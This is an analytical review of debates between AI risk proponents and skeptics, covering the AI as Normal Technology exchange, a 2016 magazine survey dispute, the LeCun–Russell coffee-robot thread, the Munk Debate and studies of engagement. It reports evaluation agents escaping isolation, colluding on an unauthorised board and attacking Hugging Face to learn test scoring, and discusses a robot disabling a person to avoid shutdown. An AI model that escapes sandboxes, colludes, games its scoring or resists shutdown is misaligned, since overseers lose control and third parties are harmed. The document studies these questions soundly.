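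Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about why adoption feels so fast. They had dismissed the feeling as a cognitive bias, but now write in the guide that they were wrong. People who adopted the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and websites multiplied. New AI capabilities reach everyone at once, so people must constantly decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this probably makes diffusion slightly faster. They don't credit a critic with the correction, so it cannot count as "claim changed" on the uptake scale.

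On that scale, the guide's responses on self-improvement, forecasting and the speed of adoption rate as "answered". Its response to the espionage analogy rates as "acknowledged" at most, because Narayanan and Kapoor give no argument against the analogy and say instead that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard. They don't address the objection to the category of speculative risk, so a reader of the two texts cannot tell how they would defend the category, though conversations may be a better way to clear up misunderstandings.

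The guide also offers good evidence for separating technology from its effects. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay about what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and that he graciously conceded this in a podcast with one of them. One forecaster's record is a small sample, but Kokotajlo is a main author of AI 2027, a scenario that depends on predicting social effects as well as technology.

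### The joint article

In July 2025 Kapoor and Larsen attended a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Over two days the participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then brought the two groups together and drafted a statement for them to revise. *Asterisk* magazine published it in November as Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

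The statement depends on the definition of "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The term means systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Of the eleven agreed claims, two depend on this definition, three are forecasts and six concern policy.

| Kind | Agreed claim | Remaining disagreement |
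|---|---|---|
| Definition | Before strong AGI, AI is a normal technology | The AI 2027 authors think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Definition | Strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived in the next decade | Whether a company could develop it in the lab |
| Forecast | AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks | How much high scores show about real work |
| Forecast | AI may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before then | Whether the failures will last five to ten years or much longer |
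| Forecast | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Policy | Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would work on strong AGI |
| Policy | Current AI should not control critical systems by itself | Whether people could safely hand over control later |
| Policy | Developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits | None stated |
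| Policy | Governments need the expertise to follow the industry | None stated |
| Policy | The spread of AI through the economy is generally good | None stated |
| Policy | A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one | Whether self-improvement would cause an explosion or run into bottlenecks |

Parts of the joint article narrow the dispute. The AI Futures Project had written that AI seemed to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, but in the joint article its members expect AI to spread through the economy fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives, as industries learn which tasks it can do reliably. They also agree that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole process only modestly, because of the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes.

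Narayanan and Kapoor also shifted their position. They argue in their essay that risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant. But if rapid, secret progress inside a company would be dangerous, governments have reason to watch development as well as deployment. The article does not present either shift as a concession to the other side.

Hardly anyone would deny that the sudden arrival of strong AGI would be abnormal, if the term means AI that can do nearly everything better than people. The two sides agree about what is normal, so they mostly dispute whether strong AGI will arrive, how soon, and by what route. When they published the joint article, Kokotajlo's median date for its arrival was 2030, Lifland's was 2035 and Larsen's was 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.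 They also think strong AGI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it could develop. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI has fully automated AI research, a possibility that Thorstad and his critics also debate.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, similarly argues in an essay on his website that AI cannot be treated as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this conditional claim and still deny that AI will advance that much.

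Narayanan and Kapoor state that if developers build and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. Few participants in these disputes have said so plainly what would prove them wrong. But the condition may be hard to apply, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system and its surroundings together. They had also warned in the guide that people might not recognise AGI even after someone had built it.

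It also has a drawback, since both sides now make similar predictions for the next few years. Slow adoption in 2026 fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's view and that of opponents who expect a normal world until the early 2030s. The signatories recognized the problem and said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures sooner.

The exchange thus reached a third turn, but an incomplete one, because the joint article quotes the guide's footnote on self-improvement without addressing the guide's arguments in order, and Alexander did not sign it. In the article, each side states the other's positions in words the other approved, which did not happen in the exchanges over Chalmers, Walsh or Thorstad. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended such adversarial collaborations in their original essay.

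### An independent critic in 2026

*AI is not normal technology* appeared on LessWrong in 2026, and its author also published it in a newsletter under the name oliviahelens. The author found the AI Futures Project's reply only after writing the piece, and says the two overlap substantially.

The essay's best point is that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they adopt. A change can take decades and still be unlike anything before it. The history of electricity may show how slowly factories reorganise, but it may not help predict what happens when a machine can do the thinking as well as the work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that slowness matters in itself because it gives people time to respond. That is true, but it is an argument about pace, and they also use history to predict that people will still have plenty to do.

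The critic also objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because if every improvement in AI also improves the team of person and AI, AI alone can never get ahead. After Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play together, and maintained for years that such teams beat the best computers. The critic says the human had become useless by about 2013.

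Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a human can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They attribute this to speed and expect few other tasks to be similar. The critic's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40% to about 90% and the obstacle was not how fast people could think. This is a strong example, though scientists still choose which proteins to study and what to do with the predictions. A fairer test than comparing AI with the human-AI team would be to remove the human and see whether the results get worse. If they don't, crediting them to a person with a tool is misleading.

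The critique is weaker where its author claims that the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion "are already being falsified". The evidence on forecasting is that language models have passed the median member of the public and were about 20% behind superforecasters, whom they were projected to match in mid-2027. But Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams, so matching those teams would not refute the prediction.

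Some readers object mainly to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the word odd for automation as broad as Narayanan expects. He and Kapoor partly agree. In the guide, they say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have conveyed that they were offering an alternative to the superintelligence view. They also reject the label "AI skeptics" because they expect AI to have profound effects, though they are skeptical about catastrophe and the speed of change.

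### The evidence by October 2026

The forecast about benchmarks is coming true. The joint article said that AI might beat the best humans by 2027 or 2028 even on the third version of ARC-AGI. GPT-6 Astra has nearly done so, though only with OpenAI's own software. Problems with a coding test also support Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about what such scores mean. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, was no longer a useful measure of ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the test's problems in training.

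Firms appear to be adopting AI gradually. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). At that pace, it would take nearly five more years to reach half of all firms. The figure doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor would want to know. The wider economy also looked ordinary in the spring. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) reported average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising jobs and pay for radiologists, whom many people had expected AI to replace.

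One forecast that both sides signed may prove wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematics is not an experimental science, people may have chosen the problems, and OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors. But if much of the work survives scrutiny, both groups will have underestimated what AI could do in a field that needs no laboratory.

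The hardest evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor to reconcile with their view is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later described the attack in a talk at the Black Hat security conference, which Willison (2026) used to construct a timeline of what he calls an accidental attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

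This happened during an evaluation rather than in a product, which contradicts the guide's statement that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", unless running a test counts as deployment. Monitoring was also too slow. According to OpenAI, the attack ended on 13 July, and the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Other features of the case fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. The agents escaped because their isolation failed, and the essay recommends stricter limits on access. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, much as the owners of the paperclip robot would have stopped to redesign it. The agents also didn't try to take over anything beyond what seemed useful for the test. But the attack shows that agents can cooperate to get around human restrictions without anyone telling them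 to, and the AI Futures Project had warned that ordinary security measures assume a system is on its owner's side. Both groups had agreed in November to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and the incident is a good reason to do so.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not refute the essay's prediction, which concerned people acting against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier donation experiment because people often give to charity willingly, and they could consistently raise the same objection here. But the finding does weaken their broader belief that skilled people are already close to the limit of persuasion. It also bears on the obstacles they expect to slow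 AI down, because a good argument, or one that sounds good, could persuade an official to speed up an approval without her acting against her own interests.

The AI Futures Project has also had to revise its forecasts. Between the publication of AI 2027 and November 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attribute the change to events and to improvements in their model, not to Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. At least one event happened earlier than in the scenario, which had the American military signing contracts with AI companies in late 2026. The military signed such contracts, worth $800 million, in the summer of 2025.

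Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book. In September 2025 they planned to finish it in late 2026 and publish it in 2027. The book would give them room for the detailed replies they left out of the essay. The attack on Hugging Face and the objection to speculative risk both need a detailed reply.

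## Exchanges in magazines, on social media and on stage

Narayanan and Kapoor said they preferred moderated conversations to trading written replies. Other academics had already taken the dispute outside scholarly publishing. In 2016 a computer scientist and two safety researchers argued in a magazine about what AI experts believe. In 2019 several leading AI researchers argued on Facebook about whether a robot would resist shutdown. Two of them, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, debated each other on stage in Toronto in 2023, and the audience voted on who was right.

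### A survey in MIT Technology Review

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, published "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took its dates for human-level AI mainly from surveys of researchers, and he offered his own survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the professional society AAAI had sent an anonymous one-question survey in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for long and significant work in AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

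| Option | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine six weeks later with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. He had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that people who chose a later date were not worried. Russell was a counterexample, since he had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey and was worried. Bostrom also thought that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell said that by Etzioni's logic, we should ignore the catastrophic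 risks of climate change.

They were right about the inference. The 20 fellows who answered "never" presumably don't fear superintelligence, but the survey doesn't show what the other 60 feared. The comparison with climate change is less exact. Cutting emissions today reduces warming later, but safety research today may not help with machines that are decades away, so a late arrival date for superintelligence can be a reason to wait even if the danger is real.

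Dafoe and Russell also cited one of Bostrom's surveys, which asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that it would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This survey is much closer to the disputed question than Etzioni's, but an outcome can be bad on balance without threatening humanity, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents feared extinction.

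Etzioni's response appeared below the reply. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He also said that both sides wanted claims about AI risk to rest on data and that both thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He did not mention the reply's objection to the survey, writing only that "we do differ on many of the details". He neither defended nor withdrew his inference from the dates experts gave to how worried they were. He also ignored the reply's answer to his complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI: engineers who study meltdowns have not forgotten that nuclear power stations produce electricity.

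By 2019 AI Impacts was citing the article as "Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think", so the magazine had probably softened the headline. The new headline still attributes to experts an opinion that the survey had not asked them for.

The exchange had three turns if we count Etzioni's article as a criticism of Bostrom. It still falls short of reciprocal engagement, because the third turn did not address the main argument of the second. The magazine's note on Dafoe gave only his post at Yale, but an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford called him a research associate there. Readers would have wanted to know about this link, because Bostrom directed the institute.

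### The robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019, Scientific American's blog network published *Don't Fear the Terminator* by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and LeCun, a New York University professor and Facebook's chief AI scientist at the time. They argue that people fear a takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together among our primate ancestors, but the drive comes from a survival instinct produced by natural selection, which AI systems never went through. A machine's intelligence can therefore serve whatever goals people give it. Zador and LeCun mention orangutans, which are intelligent but largely solitary. The females do not seek dominance, although males sometimes fight over them.

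LeCun posted the article on Facebook. A reader, Elliot Olds, objected that the worry rests on instrumental convergence, not on an instinct for power. Russell supported Olds with an example, which a forum user preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

In Russell's example, a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance of shutdown is 1%, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of fetching the coffee from 99% to 100%. Nothing else affects its reward, so the best policy is to press, and it would be even if the chance of shutdown were one in a million. The robot has no survival instinct and is serving exactly the goal it was given, so the example answers the article under the article's own assumptions.

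LeCun restated the argument correctly and gave five answers:

- The robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee.
- Only very stupid designers would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards.
- Only incompetent designers would leave themselves no way to add safeguards later.
- Any machine is open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person.
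- A second machine built only to neutralise the first would win, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Under the first answer, the robot still has a reason to protect itself until the coffee arrives, and a robot told to keep an office supplied with coffee would never finish. Safeguards are a better answer. If the robot lost as much reward for disabling a person as it gained from 100 cups of coffee, it would not press the button to gain a hundredth of a cup. But Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such conditions to list. Zador unintentionally gave an example when he suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put a forcefield around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is also something to avoid.

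Zador's main objection was that attacking people is risky, since they might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If pressing the button carried a 2% chance of retaliation that stopped the robot, the robot would do better to accept the 1% chance of shutdown. Russell answered sarcastically that 2 + 2 would not equal 4 if one of the 2s were a 3. Russell had correctly solved the problem he described, but Zador was asking whether that problem resembled real life. The risk of retaliation does make weak machines less dangerous, but it would do less to deter a machine that could expect to defeat any retaliation.

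LeCun and Russell also disagreed about what Facebook's history showed. LeCun wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He wanted to show that people can change a bad objective quickly. Russell said this proved his point, because competent people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions. LeCun called the case unremarkable because the company had noticed the side effects and corrected them.

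Both were right about Facebook, whose engineers chose a bad objective and were able to replace it. The example does not show whether people could do the same with a machine that had a reason to stop them. If someone changes the robot's goal from coffee to tea, it will fetch less coffee, so it has the same reason to resist this change as to resist shutdown. LeCun's third answer does not address this problem. Bengio came close to raising it when he suggested that a system more intelligent than people might stop them from setting its objectives. LeCun replied that people could build an equally powerful AI to set those objectives. Bengio answered that in existing systems where one network judges another, the judge tends to be biased.

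Partway through, Bengio also summarised both sides' arguments while the people he was summarising could still correct him, which nobody had done in the exchanges over Chalmers or Walsh. LeCun said the defensive machines he had in mind were more like police than soldiers, with authority only over AI systems. Zador agreed with much of the summary and conceded that value alignment is important and unsolved.

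LeCun conceded that designing good objectives is hard and that there will be mistakes. In his last comment, he listed points on which he and Russell might agree, including that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a very powerful system with a bad objective that nobody could change. Bengio had accepted that people have much more control over machines than over one another, but Russell made no substantive concessions.

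The thread has 33 comments, of which LeCun wrote nine, Bengio eight, Russell seven and Zador three. Some comments continue the writer's previous one, so counting each as a turn would exaggerate the length of the exchange. LeCun and Russell took about eight turns on the coffee argument and the questions it raised, far more than in any of the journal exchanges.

Status seems to have affected who got an answer. Olds had put the objection to LeCun directly and said he had never seen LeCun address it. LeCun did not reply to Olds, but did reply when Bengio asked him to respond to Russell's version.

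### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four speakers debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" in a sold-out Toronto concert hall. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. According to Karl von Wendt's LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, before about 40 minutes of discussion and then closing statements. Von Wendt calls himself "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark.

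The moderator had interviewed the speakers beforehand for The Hub (2023), a Canadian news site. Tegmark described three routes to disaster. An AI might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, or someone who wants to kill people might use an obedient one. The third route was that competition might force companies, armies and governments to hand their decisions to AI until people were neither in control nor needed. According to von Wendt, Bengio told the audience that he had thought superhuman AI was a long way off, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind and he now thought it might be 5 to 20 years away.

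LeCun said in his interview that AI safety is an engineering problem like the safety of turbojets, which nobody could have solved in 1930. Developers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, test them in isolation and improve them gradually. If they could not make a system safe, they would not build it, just as governments gave up on nuclear-powered rockets. Von Wendt reports that Mitchell, by contrast, said fears of extinction were speculation without scientific support, expected AI to remain below human level for a long time, and thought the subject distracted from present harms.

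The motion did not define how large a risk counts as a threat. Tegmark put the risk above 10%. LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Someone in the audience who thought the risk was 1% could reasonably have voted either way. LeCun and Mitchell also disagreed with each other. He thought superhuman AI was possible and controllable, while she did not expect it in the foreseeable future, so a vote for their side could have reflected either view.

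Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. They first showed a result of 61% to 39%, but later changed it to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, without mentioning the fault. The blog Global Nerdy gave the swing as four points.

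A swing this small could have occurred without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the hall held 1,000 people, 670 for the motion and 330 against. If 40% of supporters and 46% of opponents answered the email and voted as before, the result would be 268 to 152, or 64% to 36%. Nobody has published the number who answered, so the vote is not evidence that either side persuaded people.

In a notice the following week, Munk Debates announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. A three-point swing would not establish that, even if everyone had voted in both polls. If 200 of the 1,000 had switched to opposing the motion and 170 had switched to supporting it, the swing would still be three points, although 37% had changed sides.

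A better method is to compare each person's answers before and after an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did this with identical surveys for a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eighty-nine people completed both surveys, and their median estimate of existential risk afterwards was 70%. This method lets researchers count how many people changed their answers and by how much, but people who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public, and a shift in opinion doesn't show that the arguments were good.

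### Scores on the four norms

| | Magazine, 2016 | Facebook, 2019 | Stage, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Open to both sides, with the reply and the response on one page | Public, but on LeCun's own page | Equal time, for four invited speakers |
| Shared standards | Both sides accepted expert surveys but wanted different questions | Mathematics settled the example, but nothing settled how realistic it was | No agreed level of risk |
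| Uptake | Objection to the survey ignored | Coffee argument answered, with concessions | Some arguments answered, others only dismissed |
| Tempered equality | No sign that rank decided who got a reply | LeCun answered famous colleagues but not Olds | Equal on stage, but the organisers chose the speakers |

People who might never have replied in a journal responded in all three venues. Etzioni responded on the day the reply appeared, though not to its main point, and LeCun answered in the thread, whereas there is no known published reply from Walsh to Yampolskiy. Quick replies also let people correct misunderstandings before basing further arguments on them, as when LeCun corrected Bengio's summary.

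The participants were less successful at agreeing on what would settle the matter. Etzioni and his critics came closest, because AAAI could have asked the same fellows how likely they thought a catastrophe was. LeCun made a more useful commitment in his Hub interview, where he called language models like the one behind ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and predicted that better designs would replace them within five years. His confidence depends partly on this prediction, because he said such models would still be unsafe if they reached human-level intelligence. The five years end in June 2028, and in October 2026 the leading systems were still language models. But he made the prediction in an interview, and the motion put to the audience did not include it.

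The Facebook thread is easy to find only because a forum user copied it. The user also fixed some typing errors and offered to make changes for anyone quoted. One reader called Facebook "a terrible format for a public debate" and said they would never have seen the discussion without the copy. The *Scientific American* article does not mention the thread, so people who read only the article would not learn that Zador considers alignment unsolved.

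In his written account of the debate, von Wendt reported that Bengio put the probability of existential risk at 10% to 50%. A commenter, evidently Bengio, explained that this was an estimate for superhuman AI, taken from a show of hands at a research workshop. Von Wendt thanked him and changed the table.

Some arguments reappeared with no acknowledgment of earlier replies. According to another commenter, Mitchell said on stage that a superintelligent AI would obviously not misinterpret our goals, and her opponents missed the chance to reply that it might understand our goals without caring about them. Richard Ngo had made a similar objection to her 2021 paper in a forum comment.

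LeCun also repeated himself. In 2019 he had correctly restated Russell's argument that a machine could protect itself only in order to fetch coffee. In his 2023 interview he said his opponents believed that an intelligent system will necessarily dominate, and he rejected that belief instead of addressing Russell's argument. He also told the moderator that orangutans "don't have any desire to dominate anybody", leaving out the fighting males he and Zador had mentioned in their article.

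## Measurements of how much the two sides engage

People still discuss the disputes over Chalmers, Thorstad and LeCun partly because somebody replied. A history of exchanges leaves out critical papers that nobody answered. Suppose safety researchers answer 10 out of 100 serious criticisms. Someone who collects only the exchanges will find ten criticisms, all answered, and may conclude that safety researchers listen to their critics. The collection would look the same if they had answered 10 out of only 12.

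To find the real rate, someone would have to list the criticisms before looking for replies. They could take every paper in a fixed set of journals that disputes catastrophic risk from AI, wait a few years, and record the level each paper reached on the uptake scale. Lari did this for a single paper, searching mainstream economics journals for references to Julie Nelson's critique. No such count for AI risk has turned up. The available studies measure related things, such as who writes papers with whom and whether long discussion changes people's estimates.

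### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research, which studies harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

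They then linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the sample. They report that 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. Their separate figures for each field imply that about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 joined one of each.

Just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network matched both safety and ethics keywords, and the published percentages fit together exactly if the calculation leaves them out or assigns them to a side. The 83.1% figure therefore probably makes the two sides look more separate than they are. But a safety researcher could count as mixed by using one ethics keyword in one paper, so the mixed group is not a large number of people working in both fields.

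Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few bridging authors. In 58.0% of cases, the shortest chain of co-authors between a safety author and an ethics author passes through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how co-authorship usually works, with a few prolific people connecting everyone else. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

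Ethics researchers are an imperfect stand-in for AI risk skeptics. Someone who studies bias in hiring software may have no opinion about extinction from AI, or may fear it. Thorstad and Gallow publish their critiques in philosophy journals, which the sample leaves out, and LeCun and Mitchell are not ethics researchers. The safety group is a poor match too. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) compared the sample with a separate collection of conference papers and found that only 27.3% of the matched safety papers met a narrower definition of safety research, limited to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

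Co-authorship is also a poor measure of criticism. Lewis and Mitchell exchanged three turns with Webb's group without writing a paper together, so a co-authorship network would show no link between them. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social separation and may have missed influence through reading. They chose not to count citations, which they consider a noisy sign of how scholars receive each other's work. Citations would still be a better measure of engagement, because they at least show who acknowledged whom.

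Silva provides some evidence about a long-standing criticism that safety researchers neglect the harm AI does now. Across 69,290 papers from ten conferences, the share of papers on safety grew from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics. Of the safety papers, 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva argues that the field has defined safety in a way that excludes racial harm.

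These figures suggest that the criticism has not changed much of what safety researchers publish at conferences, but part of the contrast comes from how the papers were classified. A language model assigned each paper to one field based on its title and abstract, with ethics defined as research on the harms AI does to people and groups. It would probably have counted a safety researcher's paper on discrimination as ethics.

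### What AI experts know about the arguments

Critics can't answer arguments they haven't encountered. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large conference. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, two-thirds from academics and about a tenth from safety researchers.

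The survey asked about four ideas from the safety literature: instrumental convergence, the alignment problem, scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

| Concept | Know it well or fairly well | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
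|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

In Field's survey, 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, and another 16% knew a little about it. Field therefore understates their awareness by writing in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it. Still, most of the experts were barely familiar with the idea, and much of the case for catastrophe depends on it.

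Experts who knew the term better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

There is only weak evidence that familiarity with safety arguments makes people less likely to think the risks are overstated. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The influence may also run the other way, since people who already worry about catastrophe have more reason to read about it.

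Much of the correlation may come from the safety researchers alone. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 and academics averaged 3.27. Suppose the safety researchers also rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, and ratings across the whole sample had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The correlation would then be about −0.19 even if familiarity made no difference among the other experts.

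Field also ran a small experiment in which each participant read either a short warning by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a short news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. Five minutes of reading is a mild treatment, but if ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, Russell's summary should have had some visible effect. LeCun is a clear counterexample to that explanation, because he restated Russell's argument correctly on Facebook and still rejected it. Some experts may also know the idea without the name, since 51% expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

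Many participants did not fit either camp. Of those surveyed, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions. The sample may not be typical, because people interested in safety were probably more willing to answer.

### A reply to the popular arguments

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) studied the skeptics' arguments instead, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They write that skepticism gets plenty of space in the media but hardly any rigorous treatment in academic work. That is too strong, since Thorstad and Gallow had both published detailed critiques in 2024, but it fairly describes the three arguments the paper examines, which circulate mainly in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts. The paper sets out each argument as premises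 and a conclusion, as Chalmers had done with the argument for a singularity.

The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms by attracting investment to AI and giving technology executives control of the policy debate. Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment. They add that politicians have not forgotten present harms, citing California's governor, who signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. They accept that some distraction is possible.

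The reply is convincing about legislation but less so about research, where money and talent are limited. Silva found that safety papers have overtaken ethics papers, as a critic would expect, but that growth does not show that safety research took anything from ethics research.

The second argument is that AI endangers humanity only when combined with human failings such as recklessness, so we should work on those failings and need not devote many resources to scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues object that if the argument covers only familiar failings, it misses some dangers. For example, several careful researchers might each do something that is harmless alone but dangerous in combination. If every mistake counts as a failing, they add, the argument is trivially true, and people may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter.

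Other skeptics argue that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker advises against building one. Blake Richards and his co-authors add that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated. Swoboda and colleagues agree that people will have important chances to choose a safer course, but they doubt that people could still intervene after building a superintelligence, because by definition it would surpass humans at planning and persuasion. Even so, the definition does not show how far persuasion could make up for not controlling power stations.

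Swoboda and colleagues deliberately avoid attributing the full arguments to anyone, and say they are less concerned with exact interpretation. This keeps personalities out of the discussion, but it makes the paper hard to place on the uptake scale, because no critic has endorsed these premises. Melanie Mitchell or the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom the paper quotes, could reasonably say that she never made the refuted argument. The paper satisfies Borgerson's disclosure rule on one point by listing Risto Uuk's position at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

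### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought people from both sides together to discuss AI risk. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the participants had not spent enough time on the arguments. Partly to test this, the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 that asked each participant to spend more time.

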